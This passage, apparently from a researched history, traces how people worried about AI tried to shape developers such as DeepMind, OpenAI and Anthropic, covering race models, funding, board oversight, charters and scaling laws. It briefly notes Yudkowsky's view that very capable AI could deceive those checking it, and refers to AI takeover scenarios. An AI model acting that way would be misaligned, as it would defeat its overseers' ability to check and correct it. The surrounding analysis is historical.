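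- If every team knows every capability, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e. Otherwise (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) is added to that.

These formulas give the following results for some simple cases:

| Teams (n) | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
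| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With µ = 8 and e = 1, for instance, the risk is about 2.1% for two teams and 1.6% for five.

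Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners to compensate. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is dangerous. Full information can still be safer than partial information when enmity is low, as the last row shows, but ignorance is always safest. Safety organisations that try to work out which developer is ahead might therefore make the race worse by publishing the answer.

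Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, building trust between them, agreeing on common aims, and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. They warn that secrecy, which reduces the danger in their model, can make trust harder to build.

The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that all teams have the same enmity and the same range of possible capabilities, and that they settle on their safety levels at once, whereas real developers learn and react over years. It also leaves out regulation, as one reader noted in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper. Another reader pointed out that some safety work also makes a system more useful, so developers have a selfish reason to do it. Some of the training that keeps today's AI systems under control does make them better products. This weakens the model's assumption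 that every precaution slows a team down, but developers can still skip the precautions that don't benefit them in this way.

### DeepMind, and investment as a way to influence it

Investors could also influence a developer by owning part of it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, traces its origins to the same circle as MIRI, which included Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis wanted to stay in London. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026) of the same history reports that he found few investors there beyond some wealthy individuals.

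He and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, in August 2010, and won the backing of Peter Thiel, already one of the Institute's largest donors. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine account of the company, reports that Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the company's initial £2 million. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence, would take too long to arrive, so he was not investing to slow AI development.

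Tallinn invested because he thought AI was a threat. He told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). If a company is going to raise money anyway, it may behave better when more of the money comes from people who worry about the risks. But Tallinn ended up with only about 1% of the company, having missed the first round and invested in the next two, according to his comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*, he was also a director of DeepMind, which probably gave him more influence than his shares did.

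This was the closest anyone came to the venture-capital scheme that Legg had proposed in 2009, but a 1% shareholder had no power to slow the company down. DeepMind also needed far more money and computing power than a few worried individuals could provide, so it had to find a very large company to pay for its work.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which would have made Tallinn's stake worth about £4 million. Google also promised to set up an ethics and safety board. Tallinn told The Guardian that as far as he knew Google had not made the best financial offer, and that DeepMind chose it partly because of this promise, though he had not seen the details of the negotiations. If he was right, DeepMind's founders gave up money partly to secure outside oversight of their work, which people worried about AI had not achieved through argument alone.

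An unnamed source quoted in 1843 magazine said the board was meant to have real power. According to 9to5Google's summary of the magazine's report, Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, which stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own. The board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. All three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be members.

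Outsiders learned of the board only through a leak and had no way to tell whether it was doing anything. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board had met and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. A year later, DeepMind still would not tell The Guardian who was on the board or what it discussed. Bostrom defended the delay, saying that a board concerned with long-term questions should put quality before speed. DeepMind was more open about a separate board that reviewed its work with hospitals. That board's unpaid members were publicly named, and Suleyman said they would be free to criticise the company openly.

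The founders soon wanted more independence than the agreement gave them. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to protect DeepMind from interference by its parent company, and that he spent several years trying to separate the two or at least loosen their ties. According to Mallaby's history, as recounted in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off. For three years, lawyers and bankers pressed Google to agree.

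The options included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Google ended the talks in April 2021. DeepMind told its staff late that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Singh wrote that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. Google would therefore largely supervise itself, which the 2014 promise was supposed to prevent.

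Google has tightened its control since then. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete better with OpenAI. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running the combined unit and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

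In 2017 Tallinn told The Guardian that boards like DeepMind's were a partial solution to the moral hazards of AI, and gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of what worried him. In 2023 he told Semafor that he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that its technology would not be used for purposes such as autonomous weapons. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned after he failed.

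## 2015 to 2020: conferences, the founding of OpenAI and a grant for a board seat

Google became many people's favourite to build AGI first when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Some people who worried about advanced AI responded by inviting researchers from Google and its competitors to private conferences, while others founded a new competitor, OpenAI. In 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board.

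### The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, held its first large conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. To encourage frank discussion, the organisers kept journalists out and barred people from sharing a participant's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

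The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind as participants. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, also attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped to found OpenAI later that year. Other guests included Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and two founders of Vicarious, a Californian AI start-up. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute and several of their colleagues came from the safety organisations. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky and his allies had told MIRI that it was engaging the wrong academics. This time the guests included leading machine-learning researchers and the president of the main American association for AI research.

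Shortly afterwards, the institute published an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, with a list of research priorities. Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the first draft. More than 5,000 people signed it, including researchers at DeepMind, Vicarious and Facebook, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The letter called for more safety research but did not ask anyone to slow down. This probably explains much of its success, since Muehlhauser had asked AGI researchers both to work on safety and to slow down, and had failed to persuade Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang.

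Musk promised $10 million for research on AI safety and the future effects of AI. In July 2015, 37 research teams shared the first grants, worth about $7 million. The money paid for work on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, systems that can explain their decisions, and human control of autonomous weapons. It also helped set up a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Most recipients worked at universities or non-profit groups, so the grants enlarged the field of AI safety without giving anyone much influence over a developer.

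The institute held a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, by then a researcher there. Participants agreed on 23 principles, which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook signed. One principle was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The leading developers had therefore publicly accepted that a race would be dangerous, but the principles didn't cover how they should cooperate or what would happen if they refused.

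### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

Musk traces OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that year that Page had once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. After the quarrel, Musk and Altman spent weeks discussing their fears about who would control AI.

In May 2015 Altman, who was running the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in an email to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email and later ones. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and an early plan, listed in The Tech Emails Files, gave the mission as "to create the first general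 AI and use it for individual empowerment". The Singularity Institute had once reasoned in much the same way, but Altman could raise far more money.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. The month before, Altman had proposed that its bylaws require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI published. He and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". Fortune (2024) reported, from the company's own account, that OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors as a non-profit.

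Critics objected that a second contender would start a race. The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, shortly after the launch. OpenAI had said it wanted to distribute AI as widely as possible. Alexander feared that if everyone had access to the latest designs, the least careful developer would set the pace for the others. The race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published two years earlier supports the critics' wider objection, especially if the rivals are very hostile to each other.

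Relations between OpenAI and DeepMind were hostile. Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to kill the project before it started.

OpenAI's founders reasonably answered that Google might otherwise have no serious rival. They worried about who would control AGI as well as about accidents, and a second developer makes a monopoly less likely even if it makes an accident more likely. As predicted, Google has no monopoly in 2026 but is in a race with OpenAI.

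The founders soon began to worry about each other. In 2017 some of OpenAI's executives told Musk they feared he "could become a dictator", in an email with the subject line "honest thoughts", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board in 2018. He later sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed that mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

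### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant

Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a much larger proposal, which became a grant of $10 million a year for three years from March 2017. OpenAI could spend the money on anything. In return, Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

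Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the decision. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed some of the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Vicarious was a possible third, but published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident. This was a good forecast, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still among the leaders in 2026, whereas Vicarious turned to robotics.

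Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on the partnership, not simply on what OpenAI would do with the money. It expected to learn about the field, form relationships with top researchers, and make safety research a more respectable career. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and for careful analysis of future policy problems.

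Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was "fairly likely" to have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also preferred a close relationship with a likely leader to any particular research project, because it doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead.

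Open Philanthropy disclosed several conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties mattered because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, to judge which organisations were ahead. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before it was published. The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's importance, but they were poorly placed to judge whether the grant was a good way to influence it.

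Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but it has published little that would answer the question. Supporters say that the board seat did produce good changes but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details, so outsiders can't check the claim. OpenAI's early safety research isn't good evidence of an effect either. Its best-known result, the method of training AI on people's judgements that it developed with DeepMind, came out only three months after the grant, so the researchers must have begun the work before it.

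People also disagree about whether the money sped up OpenAI's progress. Critics argue that without it, OpenAI would have had to accept worse terms from someone else or do less research. Defenders reply that OpenAI already existed and would have raised money sooner, or asked its original backers for more of the $1 billion they had announced. OpenAI would surely have survived without the grant. But the backers gave only a small part of that sum, and the $30 million was about a fifth of everything OpenAI raised as a non-profit. The grant very likely made some difference, though Microsoft soon invested far more.

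Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, while Karnofsky was on the board. It promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company would settle the details case by case, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

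In the race model's terms, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful rival. If it kept the promise and others believed it, a careful leader would have one fewer competitor and so more time for testing. Brockman later expressed the same idea, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The early plan, by contrast, had been to create the first general AI.

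But the wording leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion, since OpenAI judges the rival. It must believe that the rival will build AGI first, which is hard to admit in a close race, when both companies may expect to win. There is no agreed way to calculate the chance of building AGI within two years, and the Charter presents that test only as a "typical" case. The rival would also have to accept the help. Another part of the Charter gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing, since it says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on what AGI does to society.

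Whether the promise could legally bind OpenAI depends on which documents include it. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, has pointed out that when OpenAI created a company to raise money from investors in 2019, the company's operating agreement put the non-profit's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise as one of the ways it had tried to give itself good incentives.

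When OpenAI reorganised again in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both asked for commitments about the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as containing those principles. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute under it. Rival developers are not parties to the memorandum, so a rival that wanted OpenAI's help could not rely on it in court.

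Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But it argued that the promise would legally bind the new company only if the certificate of incorporation included it, and the certificate did not. The group also asked OpenAI to publish any plans for carrying out the promise.

Six months later, OpenAI issued new principles that left the promise out. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) said only that OpenAI expected that it would at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the Charter and its agreements with the two states still referred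 to it. But a state would have difficulty proving that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the wording leaves so much to OpenAI's judgement. Anthropic's November 2026 warning about self-improving AI suggests roughly the situation the Charter describes, if OpenAI considers Anthropic careful enough, but the two companies were still competing.

### Counting AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, looked more broadly at who might build AGI. Its director, Seth Baum, had worked on the survey of researchers at the AGI-09 conference. He tried to find every active AGI project in the world for *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), which lists 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72, in 37 countries.

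The field had hardly grown, though. For the second survey, the researchers searched company databases and code repositories, and took suggestions from readers. They found that at least 70 projects had already existed in 2017. By 2020, 57 of these were still active and 15 new ones had appeared.

Both surveys used public information to record seven attributes of each project:

- the type of institution
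- whether it published open-source code
- any military connections
- the country or countries it worked in
- its stated goals
- how far it engaged with AGI safety
- its size

About half of the projects in 2020 belonged to private companies, and almost half were based in the United States. Five were in China, and six others operated in both countries. Nine had military connections, mostly through basic research, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. More than half of the projects said they wanted to benefit humanity.

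Most projects did no visible work on safety, and some openly dismissed the subject. Academic projects were especially inactive, while a group of companies including DeepMind and OpenAI did engage with it. Fitzgerald and colleagues worried that the growing number of companies would put profit first. But they thought that shared staff, parent organisations and collaborations might make it easier for projects to cooperate on safety.

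They measured size by the number of full-time staff. The largest projects were more than 100 times as big as the smallest, and the four largest were:

| Project | Location | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | Lausanne | academic |
| DeepMind | London | part of Google |
| Human Brain Project | Lausanne | academic |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | non-profit |

DeepMind and OpenAI became leading AI developers, while Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which were trying to simulate brains in detail, did not. The survey had the right two companies near the top, but its seven attributes could not distinguish them from the two brain projects. It also gave limited attention to the AI groups at some large technology companies because it classed their work as narrow AI, though those companies had the money and computers to change direction quickly.

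The survey did not measure computing power. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more of it. If so, a project's prospects depend heavily on how many chips it can afford, and a small team with a rich backer can overtake a larger team without one. Neither staff numbers nor the label "non-profit" shows this, and the label obscured Microsoft's 2019 agreement to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

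In 2017, Open Philanthropy also looked for talented researchers and technical progress but did not mention computing power. OpenAI's founders had a better idea of the resources required. Altman had at one point asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, but Musk later told the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that testimony at the 2026 trial showed both men had thought building AI would take enormous sums. By that standard, most of the 72 projects never had a realistic chance of reaching AGI first. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor. Fitzgerald and colleagues began collecting most of their data the following month.

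## 2020 to 2022: computing power decides the lead, and safety researchers join or found laboratories

In January 2020, OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with more computing power. Few organisations could afford to act on this finding, so fewer developers had a realistic chance of reaching AGI first. People who worried about AI had to decide how to deal with those developers. Some went to work for them, and in 2021 a group from OpenAI founded another developer, Anthropic.

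### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power. The details of the design mattered much less. Changing a model's proportions by a factor of 40, while keeping its size the same, altered the loss by only a few percent.

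The computing power needed for training is easy to estimate. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

According to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train it.

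Kaplan and colleagues found that if a developer uses its compute efficiently, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, a hundred times cuts it by about 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. These returns look poor, but they were predictable, so a developer could estimate how good a huge model would be before paying for it.

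But it could not predict what the model would be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well.

The 2020 paper was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. It advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the mistake to the schedule by which developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. A model part-way through a long schedule does worse than one at the end of a short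 schedule, so the 2020 results made training on less text look less effective than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss L to a formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. When they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), whatever the computing budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a ratio of 20 corresponds to an α of about 0.35 and a B of about 2.85 times A. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Some developers now deliberately use far more than 20, because a small model trained for longer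 is cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large, and beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Good research could therefore still put a developer ahead without using more compute. But DeepMind published the rule, so any rival with enough chips could then use it.

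### Fewer organisations could compete

Several developers matched or passed GPT-3's training compute within two years. In the table, the figures for Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG are six times the product of their parameter and token counts, and the others are from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
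| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 (2021) | AI21 Labs | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
| Gopher (2021) | DeepMind | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | DeepMind | 5.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| PaLM (2022) | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, could still match GPT-3 in size in 2021. Every larger model in the table came from a very large technology company or its subsidiary.

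*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. This cost included electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. By the same measure, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million, but buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. A developer can rent chips instead, as OpenAI did from Microsoft, but then it depends on a company that can afford to buy them.

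Developers also had to pay research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that this pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models.

This was very different from the "brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce general abilities. He thought events had supported an even stronger version of the position he had argued against Hanson in 2008. He had a point about design, but the small team he had imagined could not have paid for the hardware.

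### How to tell when AGI is a "Manhattan Project" away

A government might decide to fund the development of AGI if more money would speed up progress. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone would know when research had reached that stage. In 1932, no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that many teams could work on at once. Levin and Maas called the equivalent stage for AGI a "runway". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, a share equal to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

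They considered three possibilities: AI research was approaching the runway, was already on it, or would have no runway because AGI would follow suddenly from one last discovery. They thought the first most likely. Almost none of the top researchers said they had a full plan for AGI, and no laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year. They reasoned that if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close, the five technology companies that each spent more than $10 billion a year on research would be investing far more.

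They worried that countries might cooperate on AI safety for years while AGI seemed distant, then start racing as soon as their governments thought a huge effort could achieve it. Governments might also be mistaken about how close they were. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on a similar goal between 1983 and 1993, long before anyone knew how to reach it.

Levin and Maas wrongly thought a project on this scale would be beyond the means of private companies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned well over $80 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. Levin and Maas's second possibility now looks closer to the truth than it did in 2020, although developers have also greatly changed their training methods since GPT-3.

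Safety researchers disagreed about whether enlarging GPT-3 would lead to AGI. According to MIRI's summary of a September 2021 debate, Paul Christiano argued that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and that developers only had to keep enlarging it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that it would probably come as a surprise. He also doubted that GPT-3 would keep improving with more compute. He expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games, and expected DeepMind to build it first. The leading models of 2026 are descendants of GPT-3, but developers also train them by trial and error, as DeepMind trained MuZero.

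### Anthropic

Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper later co-founded Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined the siblings, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

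People who worried about AI supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn, who had already invested in DeepMind, led its first round in May 2021. The round raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI had raised in total as a non-profit. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He was the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which had given money to OpenAI, so his fortune had now helped two leading laboratories. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

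Anthropic's second funding round, in 2022, raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum. The round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave large sums to AI safety groups. Tallinn invested again. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. FTX's administrators sold its Anthropic shares to other investors.

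Anthropic (2021) called itself a safety and research company and said it would spend its first funding round on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer, understand and rely on. In 2023 it explained more fully why it was building such systems. It thought powerful AI was coming soon whether or not it took part. It also thought that the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable models, that some safety methods work only on a model good enough to criticise its own answers, and that a company with a leading model would have more influence over other developers and governments.

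If scaling laws hold, a company that wants to study the most capable models has to keep training bigger and more expensive ones, and no group of worried donors could pay for that indefinitely. Anthropic soon turned to ordinary investors and began selling its models. In its third funding round, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined its board, although a trust with no financial stake now elects most of the directors.

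### Should people worried about AI work for a leading laboratory?

Many safety researchers joined OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic in these years. Supporters of joining or funding the laboratories argued that careful people inside a developer could influence its decisions and do better safety research. Critics argued that the researchers who joined would bring AGI closer and come to think like their employers.

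The argument about influence is that a developer's own staff decide what to train and when to release it, so if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it is better for those people to be careful. But a senior job does not guarantee control. Amodei ran research at OpenAI and still left to start his own company. He has probably had more influence since then, because Anthropic could set an example. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents.

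Yudkowsky raised the more basic objection that one careful developer would not be enough. In 2021 he expected a second developer to have AGI about a year after DeepMind. If that was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. But he expected Facebook, hobbyists and several intelligence agencies to have it within another two years, and one of them to run it recklessly. On this view, influence over the leader gains a year or two, which is useful only if somebody can use the time to make AGI safe.

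Other experts were less sure. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, drew on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Four of them blamed careless development by companies when describing how AI might cause human extinction, which suggests that careful staff could help. Adam Gleave of FAR AI thought it an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

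The claim about better research was strong in 2021. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders could use the model but not examine how it worked, and few could afford to train one like it. Redwood Research, a new independent safety group, had not shown that it could build anything comparable. The claim is weaker now because anyone can download capable open-weight models. However, outsiders still can't study a leading developer's unreleased models without its permission.

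Yudkowsky doubted the value of this research wherever people did it. He thought methods that worked on weak models would fail on much more intelligent ones, which could deceive the people checking them. One participant in the 2021 discussions replied, much as Amodei had in 2013, that such a system would probably go wrong visibly first. If so, research on each new generation of models is valuable, but if Yudkowsky is right, it could give developers false confidence.

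The scaling paper is good evidence that safety-minded researchers helped to bring AGI closer. Amodei guided the work, and it showed every rich company what to spend its money on. Training models on people's judgements also began partly as safety research, and later helped to make ChatGPT popular. Defenders can plausibly reply that someone else would soon have discovered both, since the scaling results came mostly from small models that other laboratories could have trained. But even a year's delay would have mattered to anyone who thought safety research was running out of time. Yudkowsky himself was unsure that a delay would help, and asked what the point of two more years was if everybody died at the end of them.

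Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up the race. It trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. But by 2026 its models were among the best available and it was competing directly with OpenAI. Several of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the safety movement had been wrong to support leading AGI companies, because this had encouraged a race. The sample was small and varied, and it included nobody from MIRI, which would probably have agreed.

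The worry that researchers will come to think like their employers is partly about money. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical researcher at a leading laboratory cost about $330,000 a year, and that shares could account for more than half of a high earner's pay. Someone whose savings depend on a laboratory's success has a financial incentive to believe that it is behaving responsibly. Tallinn and Moskovitz had a similar incentive, since they owned part of Anthropic while funding organisations that might need to criticise it.

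Employees sometimes put their principles first. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its military agreement. The founders of Anthropic also left good jobs at OpenAI, but they then built the same kind of system at a company they owned. Their example therefore doesn't show that people in the industry can judge whether anyone should be building such systems.

### Yudkowsky's standard for an AGI project

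Neither joining a laboratory nor founding one would help much, in Yudkowsky's view, unless the laboratory was fit to build AGI. He and MIRI had set out in 2017 what that would take, and MIRI published his longer account in 2022. An "operationally adequate" project would need:

- leaders whom people could trust with AGI
- the ability to keep its research secret
- strong security against spies and thieves
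- a commitment to the common good
- a habit of looking for hidden ways in which its system might fail
- enough money, staff and computing power
- a high priority on alignment

It would also need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system was doing. MIRI hoped such a project would build an AGI with just enough ability to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AGI, rather than one that could do everything. People could then take their time deciding what to do next.

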